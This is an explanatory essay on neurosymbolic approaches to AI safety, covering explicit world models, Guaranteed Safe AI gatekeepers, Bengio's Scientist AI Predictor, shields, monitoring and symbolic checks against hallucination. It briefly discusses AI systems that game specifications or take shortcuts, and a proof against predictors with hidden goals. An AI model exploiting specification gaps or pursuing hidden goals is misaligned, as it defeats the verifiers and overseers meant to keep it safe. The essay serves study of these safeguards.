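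They give an even simpler shortcut than the driving one. A system sees three images of digits and is trained only on the rule that the first two digits must add up to the third. It can satisfy this rule by reading every image as 0, since 0 + 0 = 0. Human feedback on the answers wouldn't necessarily help in such cases, because it mostly acts on a model's behaviour and doesn't ensure that the symbols inside mean what people intend.

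The computer scientist Drew McDermott warned about a version of this problem in 1976, in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. Programmers were giving parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND and GOAL, and crediting the programs with abilities that only the names suggested. McDermott proposed using a meaningless name such as G0034 instead, and seeing whether the programmer could still convince anyone that the code implemented some part of understanding.

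The same test works for concepts. An engineer could rename "red light" as "C17", collect the images that activate it and ask a colleague what it detects. For the network with the driving shortcut, the colleague would see traffic lights and pedestrians, and would be unlikely to answer "red lights". Changing the names can fix a network that has only shuffled its concepts, so that it reports 8 for every 4, but it can't separate two concepts that the network has merged into one.

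## What would an explicit world model add, and do such models work?

The driving rule gives the right action for each situation, but it doesn't predict what happens next. A world model predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Many world models are neural networks that turn an embedding of the current situation and an action into an embedding of the next situation. Such a network can predict well, but to find out whether it ever predicts an accident, an engineer has to run it many times and look at the results. An explicit world model is instead a readable description of states, actions and their effects, which a program can run or check.

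### A door, an alarm and a key

Suppose a delivery robot has to enter a storeroom. Its world model contains three yes-or-no facts: whether the door is open, whether the alarm is on, and whether the robot holds the key. The robot has two actions.

| Action | Possible only if | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switch off the alarm | Robot holds the key, alarm is on | Alarm is off |
| Open the door | Door is closed, alarm is off | Door is open |

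Every other fact stays as it was. The requirement is that the door is never open while the alarm is on. Three facts allow 2³ = 8 states, and two of those states break the requirement, one with the key and one without.

At the start, the door is closed, the alarm is on and the robot holds the key. A checker can list every state that the robot can reach:

1. Door closed, alarm on, key held. The robot can only switch off the alarm.
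2. Door closed, alarm off, key held. The robot can only open the door.
3. Door open, alarm off, key held. The robot can do nothing more.

Neither forbidden state is on the list, so the requirement holds however long the robot runs.

Now suppose the real alarm switches itself back on after ten minutes. The robot opens the door, spends fifteen minutes inside, and sets off the siren. The proof was correct and covered every state the robot could reach in the model, but the model didn't include the timer.

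An engineer can add an event, "the alarm comes on", which is possible whenever the alarm is off. The checker then finds that switching off the alarm, opening the door and waiting can lead to a forbidden state. If the engineer rewires the alarm to stay off while the door is open, and adds that condition to the event, the forbidden states become unreachable again. Adding the condition without changing the wiring would also restore the proof, but the real alarm would still sound with the door open.

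### The claimed benefits

People can inspect an explicit model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that a world model should ideally be interpretable because people have to trust it, and that writing it down reveals the designers' assumptions. An alarm installer, for example, could read the two rows above and ask about a timer. Dalrymple and colleagues want AI to follow other safety-critical industries, where developers have to state the premises behind a safety claim and regulators can reject those premises.

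A planner can also search the model for a plan. If the goal is an open door, it finds the two-step plan without any training. LLM+P relies on this kind of planner. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a planner can look for plans that both reach the goal and satisfy a safety requirement, so that each plan is correct by construction. Classical planners need yes-or-no facts and actions whose outcomes are certain, though later planners can handle outcomes that depend on chance.

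The third benefit is proof, because the list of reachable states covers every possible delivery, not just the ones somebody tested. But thirty true-or-false facts already allow more than a billion states, so checkers for larger models need ways to treat many states together.

Finally, an engineer can repair an error locally. Adding the timer took one new row and didn't change the others. A neural world model would need retraining, like the driving network. But the rows interact, so the engineer still has to rerun the checker after each edit.

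These benefits would matter little if writing a good model were as hard as extracting good decision rules. Dalrymple and colleagues expect writing the model to be easier in many cases, since the rules of chess are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well, though they call this an empirical question. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, make the same argument about Go, whose rules fit on one page of code while strong play takes a large network. They add that a short model can generate unlimited practice data. AlphaGo became superhuman by training on games it played under the rules of Go, so it wasn't limited to imitating human experts.

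Board games are favourable examples, because people invented the rules and the rules are complete. Bengio and colleagues also cite physics, where short equations govern molecules whose behaviour takes a lot of computation to work out. But even perfect equations wouldn't be enough to tell us whether a molecule is toxic, because, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge, that also depends on the state of human cells, which someone has to measure.

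### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues use "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of designs with three parts. A world model describes how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that others can check. In the storeroom example, the world model is the table of actions, the specification is the requirement about the door, and the verifier is the program that lists the reachable states. The AI system itself can remain an opaque network, because the guarantee covers what it does.

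They rank world models by how much safety each kind would give if it worked. The examples in the last column apply their scale to the storeroom.

| Level | World model | In the storeroom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None | A robot trained only on past deliveries |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A network that predicts the next camera image |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people made | A network that proposes alarm models and gives enough weight to the manufacturer's own |
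| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | A table in which an alarm engineer has approved every row |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they simplify the laws of physics soundly | A proof that the circuit and the lock behave as the table states |
| 5 | None, because the requirement holds in every possible world | A proof that the robot never sends the command "open" |

The highest level needs no assumptions about the world, but it can only cover the system's outputs. A requirement about a siren or an injury needs a model that links outputs to outcomes.

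Because any model may be wrong, they suggest carrying the doubt into the guarantee. Suppose a proof covers *n* steps and the model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step. The requirement should then hold in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a thousand, this gives about 90% for 100 steps but 37% for 1,000. A proof about a long-running system therefore needs an extremely accurate model. No proof can supply the value of ε, so somebody has to estimate it from observations, and the future may differ from the past.

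People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate. They propose listing things a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and having the verifier check that the requirement holds for each one. This keeps the model readable, but fewer of the AI's actions pass the check as the list grows.

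### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues propose a system that explains the world but has no goals in it, which they call "Scientist AI". Its world model generates theories about causes, and a neural network answers questions by averaging over them. Each theory has a weight proportional to

how well it predicts the data × 2^(−length in bits)

so a theory loses half its weight for each extra bit that it takes to write down.

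Suppose the theory that the alarm stays off takes 10 bits, and the theory that it comes back on after ten minutes takes 12. The robot has made only short visits, so both fit the data equally well. Their weights are in the ratio 4 : 1, or 80% and 20%, so the system puts the risk of a siren during a twenty-minute visit at 20%. Ordinary training might have settled on the simpler theory and put the risk near zero. One long visit that ends in a siren would rule out the first theory.

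The average can include only theories that the system has found. If none of them includes a timer, the estimated risk is zero, even if the average is calculated correctly. Bengio and colleagues concede that no feasible search can guarantee finding every good theory, and suggest starting from all the theories that human scientists have proposed. They also report that the methods they want to use had so far worked only for short theories in narrow domains.

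A later design makes the model less explicit. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a network, the Predictor, that estimates the probability that a statement in ordinary language is true. Another network can propose intermediate statements for the Predictor to assess, and the system can show these to the user as an explanation. The training data separates claims from facts, so that "the installer claimed that the alarm has no timer" isn't recorded as "the alarm has no timer". The paper gives requirements for this step but no finished algorithm.

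A user could read and dispute the intermediate statements, which has some value. But what the Predictor has learned remains in its weights, and there is no table of actions for a checker to go through. The paper instead proves that, under stated assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a Predictor that causes harm through hidden goals of its own. The proof measures harm by the ideal probabilities given the training data, so it doesn't cover hazards that the data doesn't reveal, just as the storeroom proof didn't cover the timer.

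LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio leads research, is developing the system. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the argument a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee, and proposes experiments to test them. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million to the work.

### A change of plan at ARIA

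Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple designed for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), was to be the largest public test of guaranteed safe AI. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could run safety-critical systems under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

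ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) reported that the programme had cancelled its search for a team to develop specialised AI for this work. Dalrymple explained that general models were improving so fast that they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to software for writing and checking formal models. It also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application, according to its *Safeguarded AI*. In the programme's revised thesis, also titled *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

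ARIA chose cybersecurity for its urgency and quick feedback. The choice also makes the modelling easier, because a firewall handles messages in a format that people have already defined, whereas a model of a power grid must also cover weather, ageing equipment and customers. There is a good precedent in an earlier American programme, where formally verified software held up when experts tried to break into real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Ammann notes that the effort of proof has historically scaled poorly with the size of the system, and ARIA hopes AI will change this.

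The physical projects that ARIA had already funded are continuing. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains before building mathematical models of the process, which gives an idea of the labour involved. ARIA changed its plans before testing explicit world models, so they have not failed a test, but the case for using them in messy physical settings remains mostly untested.

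### Language models that write world models

Much of that labour disappears if language models can write the world model. In *WorldCoder* (2024), Tang, Key and Ellis had a language model write a Python program that predicts the result of each action. The agent acts, records what happens, and has the language model revise the program until it reproduces every recorded step. The program must also be optimistic, meaning it must predict that at least one plan reaches the goal. In the storeroom, this would favour programs in which the door can open, and the agent would find out whether it does by trying it.

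The WorldCoder paper tested its agent on simulated household tasks and grid worlds, including Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Neural agents that learned by trial and error took more than a million steps to learn Sokoban levels with two boxes, while WorldCoder needed far fewer. The language model had probably read about Sokoban in training, which gave it a head start. But the same kind of model played badly when it chose each move directly, so the program and the planner also contributed. The agent could also carry its knowledge to a new environment by editing the program, which supports the claim about local repair.

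One long program becomes hard to write and fix as the world gets more complicated. *PoE-World* (2025), by Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, uses many short ones, each of which predicts some small aspect of what happens. The system multiplies their predictions after raising each to a learned weight:

P(next state) ∝ p₁^w₁ × p₂^w₂ × …

Suppose a ball could move to position 4, 5 or 6. A program for straight motion gives these positions probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, and a program for bounces gives them 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. With equal weights of 1, position 4 gets 47% and position 6 gets 41%. If training doubles the weight of the bounce program, position 4 rises to 88%. Each program is easy to read, but a person also needs the weights to work out what the model predicts, and the prediction gets harder to work out as the number of programs grows.

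PoE-World learned models of two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, from only a few observations, whereas neural world models usually need far more data. The learned models were good enough to plan with, including on levels PoE-World hadn't seen. However, PoE-World starts from a list of objects and their positions rather than pixels, so another program has to do the perception first.

*Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), by Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a system in which a language model uses a game's written rules and some recorded play to write code that lists the legal moves, updates the state and detects the end of the game. A search program then uses this code to choose moves. For games with hidden cards, the language model also writes code that guesses the hidden state. The researchers tested the system on ten games, four of which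 they had invented so that the model couldn't have seen them before. It matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly, in nine of the ten.

In this comparison, the same sort of network does better when it writes the rules as code and a separate program does the search. The recorded games are used to test the code, but they have the same limitation as the robot's short visits. If a rule never came into play in the recordings, the code can pass the tests even if it has that rule wrong.

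*Text2World* (2025), a benchmark by Hu, Chen and colleagues, tests whether a language model can produce a planning description like the storeroom table from a description in words alone. It scores whether the result runs and, separately, whether its preconditions and effects are right. A table that left out "alarm is off" as a condition for opening the door would be wrong but would still run. Models trained to reason did best, but even they had limited success. The models tested were from early 2025, and current ones are much stronger, so the scores are a poor guide to what is possible now.

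Marra and colleagues cite a related result on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. Systems that trained a network and a symbolic component together chose good moves with more discs than they had trained on, and did better than purely neural systems. Together, these experiments are good evidence that explicit models reduce the data a system needs and carry over to new cases in worlds with fixed rules. They are weaker evidence about kitchens and hospitals, where nobody supplies a list of the relevant objects. Bengio and colleagues observed in 2025 that methods based on a world model performed best when the model was given, as in games, but had generally done worse when a system had to learn it.

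### Shielding

A shield is a symbolic layer that blocks any action that would break a specification. Mättas and colleagues trace the idea to research on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Marra and colleagues note that a shield can also prevent dangerous experiments during training.

A shield often has to look more than one step ahead. In the storeroom with the timer, before anyone rewires the alarm, opening the door while the alarm is off breaks no rule. But the timer can then switch the alarm on, and the robot can't prevent it. A shield can handle this by working backwards. It lists the forbidden states, adds every state from which an outside event could lead to a listed one, and repeats until there is nothing to add. The list then includes "door open, alarm off", so the shield never lets the robot open the door, which is safe but prevents all deliveries.

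The guarantee depends on perception as well as the model. Suppose the engineer fixed the alarm, but the robot's sensor misreads it 1% of the time, and the alarm is on in half the cases. Of every 1,000 door openings the shield allows, about ten will set off the siren, even though the shield applied its rule correctly each time. The errors may also be systematic, as with the driving network that reports pedestrians as red lights. Marra and colleagues conclude that a shield may have to offer probabilities instead of certainty, and that looking further ahead can greatly increase the computation.

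The Predictor's guardrail works like a shield, but it is learned. It compares the odds of harm if the system gives an answer with the odds if it withholds the answer, and blocks the answer if the difference in their logarithms exceeds a threshold. If answering raises the risk from 1% to 2%, the difference is about 0.7, but if it raises the risk from 20% to 21%, the difference is only 0.06. Because the guardrail uses probabilities, it can cover harms that nobody could define in logic. But the probabilities come from the Predictor itself, so a person can't check them as they could check the storeroom table.

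The usual remedy for errors in the model is continued monitoring. Ammann's plan includes software that compares incoming observations with the model and reports mismatches, such as an alarm that is on when the model represents it as off. This would detect the timer, but only after it had gone off. Dalrymple and colleagues add that a system needs a trustworthy backup for when a mismatch is found, because just switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous.

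### Objections and replies

Critics object that the world is too complicated for anyone to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. They also argue that an AI system could be a serious danger only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would show that accurate models are possible. The point about explicit assumptions is persuasive. The argument from danger does not show that an accurate model can be made explicit, because a dangerous system might store its model in billions of weights, where no person could read it and no verifier could use it.

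A model of something as large as a hospital might also be too long to read, even if every line were clear. People could at least skip the proofs. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but a few hundred lines of code are enough to check one, so people need to trust only the checker. They would still have to review the model, because a checker will accept a correct proof about the wrong storeroom. Ammann recognises that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, and is funding tools that would point reviewers to edge cases and hidden assumptions. It is not yet known how well such tools work on a very large model.

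The specification may also fail to capture what people want. In the storeroom, the robot can switch off the alarm, open the door and leave both that way all night. This meets the requirement but lets anyone walk in. Marra and colleagues warn that a system can provably satisfy its formal specification without doing what the user intended. The risk grows with the system's ability to plan, because a more capable planner is more likely to find a plan that meets the specification but not the user's intention.

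Dalrymple and colleagues answer that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of the aim, so the problem isn't unique to theirs. They recommend starting with narrow requirements that people can state fully, for example that nobody can log in to a machine without the right credentials, or that a DNA synthesiser can't produce certain pathogens. For broader aims such as avoiding "harm", they suggest using several specifications at once, or letting neural networks define some of the terms. A network that defines "harm" would make the specification more flexible, but it would also make part of the specification unreadable to the people who are supposed to check it.

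## Do symbolic components reduce hallucination?

Explicit world models suit tasks whose rules someone can write down. Most people use language models for work that is harder to reduce to rules, such as finding facts and summarising documents. The usual complaint there is hallucination, when a model makes a fluent statement that is false or that its sources don't support. Symbolic components catch some of these errors very reliably, but there is much less evidence that they reduce hallucination more than giving the model the same information in plain text.

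### Three kinds of error

Suppose a shop's policy reads "Customers may return unopened items within 30 days." A customer who bought a kettle 40 days ago asks the shop's assistant about returning it. The assistant can make three kinds of error.

| Error | Example | What could catch it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A false fact | "Our head office is in Lima", when it is in Santiago | A knowledge graph that contains the address |
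| A claim the source doesn't support | "The policy says returns are free", when it doesn't mention cost | A program that compares the answer with the policy, which works best for dates, prices and serial numbers |
| A conclusion that doesn't follow | "The limit is 30 days and you bought it 40 days ago, so you can return it" | A solver that has the policy as a rule |

An answer can contain one error without the others. If returns are free, the second claim is true but unsupported. If the shop cut the limit to 14 days last week and forgot to update the document, "the limit is 30 days" is supported but false.

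Researchers don't all count the same errors as hallucinations. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) counts only unsupported claims and treats faulty reasoning, such as "1+1=3", as a separate problem. *VERAFI* (Akinfaderin and Subramanian, 2025), which describes a system that answers questions about company accounts, also counts calculation errors made using the right documents. A system could therefore have a low hallucination rate by *HalluHard*'s definition and still reason badly.

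### A fair comparison

To find out what symbols contribute, researchers would have to test the same model on the same questions in three conditions:

1. The model alone.
2. The model with the relevant facts as plain text.
3. The model with the same facts and the symbolic component.

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly alone, 80% with the relevant facts as text in its prompt, and 82% with the same facts in a knowledge graph. A vendor could truthfully advertise a gain of 22 points, but 20 of them came from the facts and only two from the graph. Only the difference between the text and graph scores measures what the symbols add. The KBLaM paper includes the text condition, and on made-up triples its system answered about as well as the same model with the facts in its prompt.

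### How much do models still hallucinate?

Fan and colleagues compared the first two conditions, with web search as the source of text. They wrote 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and used another language model to generate two follow-up questions in each conversation. Outside programming, the models had to cite a source for each factual claim. A third language model looked up the source, read its full text where possible, and counted the claim as a hallucination if the source was wrong or didn't support it. For programming, it counted a response as a hallucination if the response used a nonexistent package or function.

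| Hallucination rate | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medicine | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

The rates are high partly because the questions are hard. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-5-thinking with search was 95.1% accurate. Current rates on this test are probably lower, because today's models are stronger than these two, which date from late 2025, and Fan and colleagues found that the more capable models in a family hallucinated less. Without thinking or search, the average fell from 71.8% for GPT-5 to 58.8% for GPT-5.2. The judge also makes mistakes. On about 120 claims about research papers,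 it agreed with people 87.9% of the time on whether a source supported a claim, while the two people agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

Search was much better at fixing wrong references than at fixing claims that their sources didn't support. On the research questions, it cut the share of claims with a wrong reference from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2-thinking. The share of unsupported claims fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2-thinking. In one example, a model cited the real SimpleQA paper but wrote that its questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge", although the paper requires answers that don't change over time.

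This is discouraging for symbolic checkers. A program can easily look up whether a paper exists, but most of the errors that remain after search concern what the paper says, and checking those requires reading it. A simpler remedy for some of these errors is to let the models open PDFs, since many papers were available mainly in that format and the models couldn't open PDF links from their search results.

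### Knowledge graphs against plain text

In ordinary retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program splits documents into short passages, finds the ones whose embeddings are closest to the question's, and adds them to the model's prompt. Graph-based versions, often called GraphRAG, first use a language model to turn the documents into a graph. *RAG vs. GraphRAG* (Han, Shomer and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches in nearly identical setups, with the same documents, the same embeddings and the same model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, to write the answers. Of the studies in this section, it comes closest to comparing the second and third conditions.

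Most questions in Natural Questions need only one fact, while those in HotpotQA and MultiHop-RAG need facts from several places. The last column covers the MultiHop-RAG questions that the documents can't answer, where the model should say it doesn't have enough information. The first two scores are F1, and the others are accuracy.

| What the model reads | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MultiHop-RAG | Unanswerable questions |
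| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passages | 64.8 | 60.0 | 67.0 | 96.0 |
| Triples only | 34.3 | 25.0 | 41.2 | 98.7 |
| Triples and their source text | 50.3 | 42.6 | 48.5 | 97.3 |
| Part of the graph, with summaries of small clusters | 63.0 | 61.7 | 69.0 | 80.1 |
| Summaries of large clusters | 54.5 | 45.2 | 64.4 | 19.3 |
| Passages chosen with the help of a graph (HippoRAG2) | 61.0 | 63.0 | 70.3 | 85.7 |
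| A tree of summaries, with no knowledge graph (RAPTOR) | 60.0 | 61.3 | 68.8 | 90.0 |

Triples alone did far worse than passages. Han and colleagues found that the graph contained only about 65% of the entities that appear in the answers. For example, a document might state that Santiago is the capital of Chile but that Congress meets in Valparaíso. If the language model extracts only (Santiago, capital of, Chile), searching the graph won't show where Congress meets.

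Graphs helped when a question needed several documents, and the best method used the graph only to choose which passages the model read. But the gain over ordinary retrieval was about three points, and RAPTOR achieved roughly half of it without a knowledge graph. Part of the benefit may therefore come from organising the text better, which doesn't require symbols.

The last column, which shows how often the model wrongly answered unanswerable questions, matters most for hallucination. The rate was 4% with ordinary passages, 14% with HippoRAG2, and 81% with the summaries of large clusters. The graph methods that improved accuracy on hard questions therefore also made the model more likely to invent an answer when there was none. The model that saw only triples had the lowest rate, probably because it rarely had enough information to answer anything.

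A better graph didn't remove this problem. When the researchers switched to the 70-billion-parameter Llama and built the graph with GPT-4o instead of the smaller GPT-4o-mini, overall accuracy on MultiHop-RAG rose from 71.2% to 75.1%, but accuracy on the unanswerable questions fell from 88.7% to 81.1%. Ordinary retrieval scored 65.8% overall and 91.4% on the unanswerable questions.

Graph methods also take more time and tokens. Ordinary retrieval took 135 seconds to prepare the MultiHop-RAG documents, while two graph methods took 5,560 and 7,702 seconds. On another set of long documents, HippoRAG2 used nearly seven times as many tokens in total as ordinary retrieval. Developers with enough time and computing power may do best to use both kinds of retrieval. On MultiHop-RAG with the larger Llama, giving the model the results of both improved on the better single method by 6.4%.

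Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *When to use Graphs in RAG*, argue that the usual tests put graphs at a disadvantage. A typical question, such as who founded a company and where that person was born, takes only two lookups. A graph should be more useful for explaining why the company failed in a market, since the answer might connect late entry, supply problems and fines. They therefore built a benchmark from medical guidelines and old novels, with tasks that range from looking up a fact to retelling a scene as a newspaper article. They also score the graph and the retrieved material separately from the answer, so researchers can tell whether a mistake came from a missing triple or from how the model used the material it retrieved.

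More open-ended tasks are harder to score. Han and colleagues had GPT-4o choose between summaries written with and without a graph, and in some comparisons its choice changed when they swapped the order of the two summaries. The order also affected a newer judge, GPT-5.4, but less. Earlier work that found graphs better for summarising whole collections had relied on this kind of judge.

### Queries checked against an ontology

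A model can also write a formal query and let a database find the answer. The best-known result in favour of knowledge graphs comes from this approach. *A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs* (2023), by Juan Sequeda and colleagues, reports that GPT-4 answered 16.7% of business questions correctly when it queried an ordinary SQL database, which stores data in tables, and 54.2% when it queried a knowledge graph of the same data. The researchers worked at data.world, which sold data-management software built on knowledge graphs, so they had a commercial interest in the outcome.

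The comparison doesn't isolate the graph's effect, because the model also received an ontology in the second case. Suppose a table has a column called "amt_3" that holds the value of approved claims. A model that sees only the column's name has to guess what it means, but the ontology explains it. To find out whether the graph mattered, the researchers would have had to give the same explanations to the model that wrote SQL queries. Their conclusion fits this reading, since they call on companies to invest in the "context" of their databases. GPT-4 is also more than three years old, so the percentages are now mainly of historical interest.

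The follow-up, *Increasing the LLM Accuracy for Question Answering* (2024), adds a component that plain text can't replace, a program that checks each query against the ontology without using a language model. A language model then repairs the queries that fail. For example, if the ontology states that "capital of" links a city to a country, the program can reject a query for countries that are the capital of a city. It will reject that query every time, and an engineer can see which rule the query broke. But the program would accept a query for the capital of Peru when the user had asked about Chile, because that query is consistent with the ontology.

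### Checking a finished report

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes HAIMEDA, a system that uses different checks for different kinds of claim. It helps an expert witness in Germany write reports on damaged medical devices. The system runs on the expert's own computer for legal reasons and uses a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

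Before the model writes anything, a program checks whether it has enough information. One rule is

(device type ∧ serial number ∧ category) ∨ (category ∧ damage description ∧ party)

where ∧ means "and". If the serial number is missing, the second half of the rule can still be satisfied. If neither half is, the system doesn't let the model write the section, since it might invent the missing details.

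After the model has written a section, a program extracts dates, numbers and identifiers and compares them with the source material. It treats 2024-11-03 and 03.11.2024 as the same date, but flags a serial number with one wrong character. Exact comparison doesn't work for whole sentences, so the system combines five measures of similarity, including shared keywords and the closeness of embeddings.

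Sigloch and Benzmüller tested each check 100 times on text in which they had planted errors or deleted information.

| Check | Invented content caught | Missing content caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules applied before writing | – | 100% |
| Dates, numbers and identifiers | 83% | 90% |
| Key phrases | 76% | 90% |
| Whole statements | 72% | 65% |

The program compares two dates exactly, but it still missed 17% of the invented values. It first has to find the values in ordinary prose, and Sigloch and Benzmüller note that the results depend on how well their extraction patterns cover the domain. The check on whole statements is more neural than symbolic and has the weakest results.

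These figures measure how many false statements the checker catches. A checker also has to avoid flagging true ones, and the main results don't include a false alarm rate. Suppose a set of reports contains 1,000 statements, of which 50 are false. The checker would catch 36 of them. If it also flagged 10% of the 950 true statements, the expert would get 131 warnings, and about a quarter of them would point to actual errors.

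The expert took about 30% less time to write three reports with HAIMEDA than three comparable ones without it. Writing took half as long, but the final review took twice as long. That may be a good trade for a legal document, though six reports by one person aren't enough to establish it. The researchers didn't test HAIMEDA without its symbolic parts, so nobody knows how much those parts reduce errors in finished reports.

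### Rules in the prompt

VERAFI shows how broadly the label "neurosymbolic" can be applied. Akinfaderin and Subramanian, of Amazon Web Services, tested several versions of a system that answers questions about the financial filings of four companies. Factual correctness was 52.4% with retrieval alone, 90.4% with an agent that could plan, search the web and use a calculator and Python, and 94.7% when they added what they call a neurosymbolic policy layer.

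The layer is a set of more than 80 rules for accounting and regulation. One of them defines return on assets as net income divided by average total assets. Suppose a company earned $10 million while its assets grew from $80 million to $120 million. Its average assets are $100 million, so the return is 10%. The rule would help keep a model from dividing by the year-end figure instead, which gives 8.3%.

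However, no solver applies the rules. Amazon's software translates them into logic and produces a plain-language version of each, which the published procedure then pastes into the prompt. The "neurosymbolic" system is therefore an example of the second condition, a model given the facts as text. The calculator and Python, which do carry out exact symbolic operations, are in the version not labeled neurosymbolic. It is unknown how much they contributed to the 38-point gain, because the researchers added web search and planning at the same time.

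The last 4.3 points may also be noise. The paper doesn't give the number of questions, but its recall and hit-rate scores for retrieval are all multiples of 1/21, which suggests there were only 21. A gain of 4.3 points would then amount to less than one question's worth of score. A language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged the answers.

The rules don't make the answers more transparent either. The prompt includes the instruction "DO NOT mention rule IDs or validation details in your response". An accountant who reads the answer sees a calculation and its sources, but not the rule that led the model to use average assets.

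### Amazon's automated reasoning checks

Amazon sells a service that runs such rules through a solver. A customer uploads a policy, the service translates it into logic, and the customer can review the result. The service then translates a language model's answers as well and checks them against the policy. *Minimize generative AI hallucinations with Amazon Bedrock Automated Reasoning checks* (2025) lists three possible verdicts: valid, invalid and no data. In the kettle example, "you can return it after 40 days" is invalid, while "our head office is in Lima" gets "no data" because the returns policy doesn't cover addresses.

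AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) claims "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" and "provable assurance". The accuracy figure could mean that 99% of the answers the checker approves are correct, or that it approves 99% of the correct answers. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are correct. Under the first reading, the checker might approve only 300 answers, 297 of them correct, and fail to approve the other 603 correct answers. Under the second, it might approve 891 of the 900 correct answers and also half of the wrong ones. VERAFI's results don't show which reading is closer to the truth, because VERAFI uses the service to write rules and never to check answers.

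The proof applies only to the translated policy and answer. The translation can be wrong, as with the contracts in *Know Your Limits*. In an example from *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026), the solver returns the same verdict even when ">" becomes "<". Even a perfect translation doesn't help if the shop's policy is out of date.

HKU SPACE's *Build verifiable explainability into financial services workflows with automated reasoning checks* (2025), a repost of an Amazon article, acknowledges that the method needs precise rules and can't handle ambiguous situations or subjective decisions. The method therefore suits questions about eligibility and limits much better than requests to summarise research papers, where Fan and colleagues found many errors.

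A language model trained to judge answers could replace the solver and would handle vaguer claims. *Position* (2026), which argues for symbolic checking, objects that such judges are only probably right, and that even strong ones accept too many wrong answers to keep violations below 1%. That is a good reason to use a solver for the rules a company can state exactly. But a solver doesn't make the translation any more reliable, and most of what a language model writes can't be checked against an exact rule.

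### Mathematical definitions

Mathematics should suit ontologies because its terms already have exact definitions. Labre (2026), in *Ontology-Guided Neuro-Symbolic Inference*, tested this with OpenMath, a public collection of formal definitions for mathematical symbols. For each of 500 competition-style problems, a program retrieved definitions that seemed relevant and added them to the prompt. Labre compared three small models with and without the definitions, and varied how relevant a definition had to be for the program to include it.

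When each model had one attempt per problem, the definitions helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, at every setting. Gemma2-9B did slightly worse when the program included loosely related definitions and better when it filtered them more strictly. Gemma2-2B did worse at every setting. On the hardest problems, with unfiltered definitions, accuracy rose by 3.7 points for Qwen and fell by 3.0 for Gemma2-9B.

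Irrelevant definitions may have caused the losses. OpenMath covers algebra better than geometry or word problems, and 65.8% of the problems had no closely related definition. Without a strict filter, a model counting the ways to seat six guests might receive a definition of matrix multiplication. Accurate but irrelevant information can distract a model, as it did when K-BERT received triples without a mask.

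Some of the largest effects are hard to trust because few problems passed the strictest filter. With that filter, Qwen gained 33.3 points in geometry, and both Gemma models lost 11.1 points in number theory when they had several attempts. One extra right answer out of three would produce the first figure, and one extra wrong answer out of nine would produce the second. With up to five attempts, all three models improved overall when the program applied no filter, but that test counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right, and a user who doesn't know the answer can't tell which attempt is right.

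Labre hopes ontologies will one day check a model's mathematics the way a compiler checks a program. The experiment didn't test this, because it never checked the answers against the formal definitions. It also had no comparison using ordinary textbook definitions, so any gain might have come from the extra information rather than its formal source.

### What a checker gives up

A checker can reduce errors simply by blocking answers, and so can a model that guesses less. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA:

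| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

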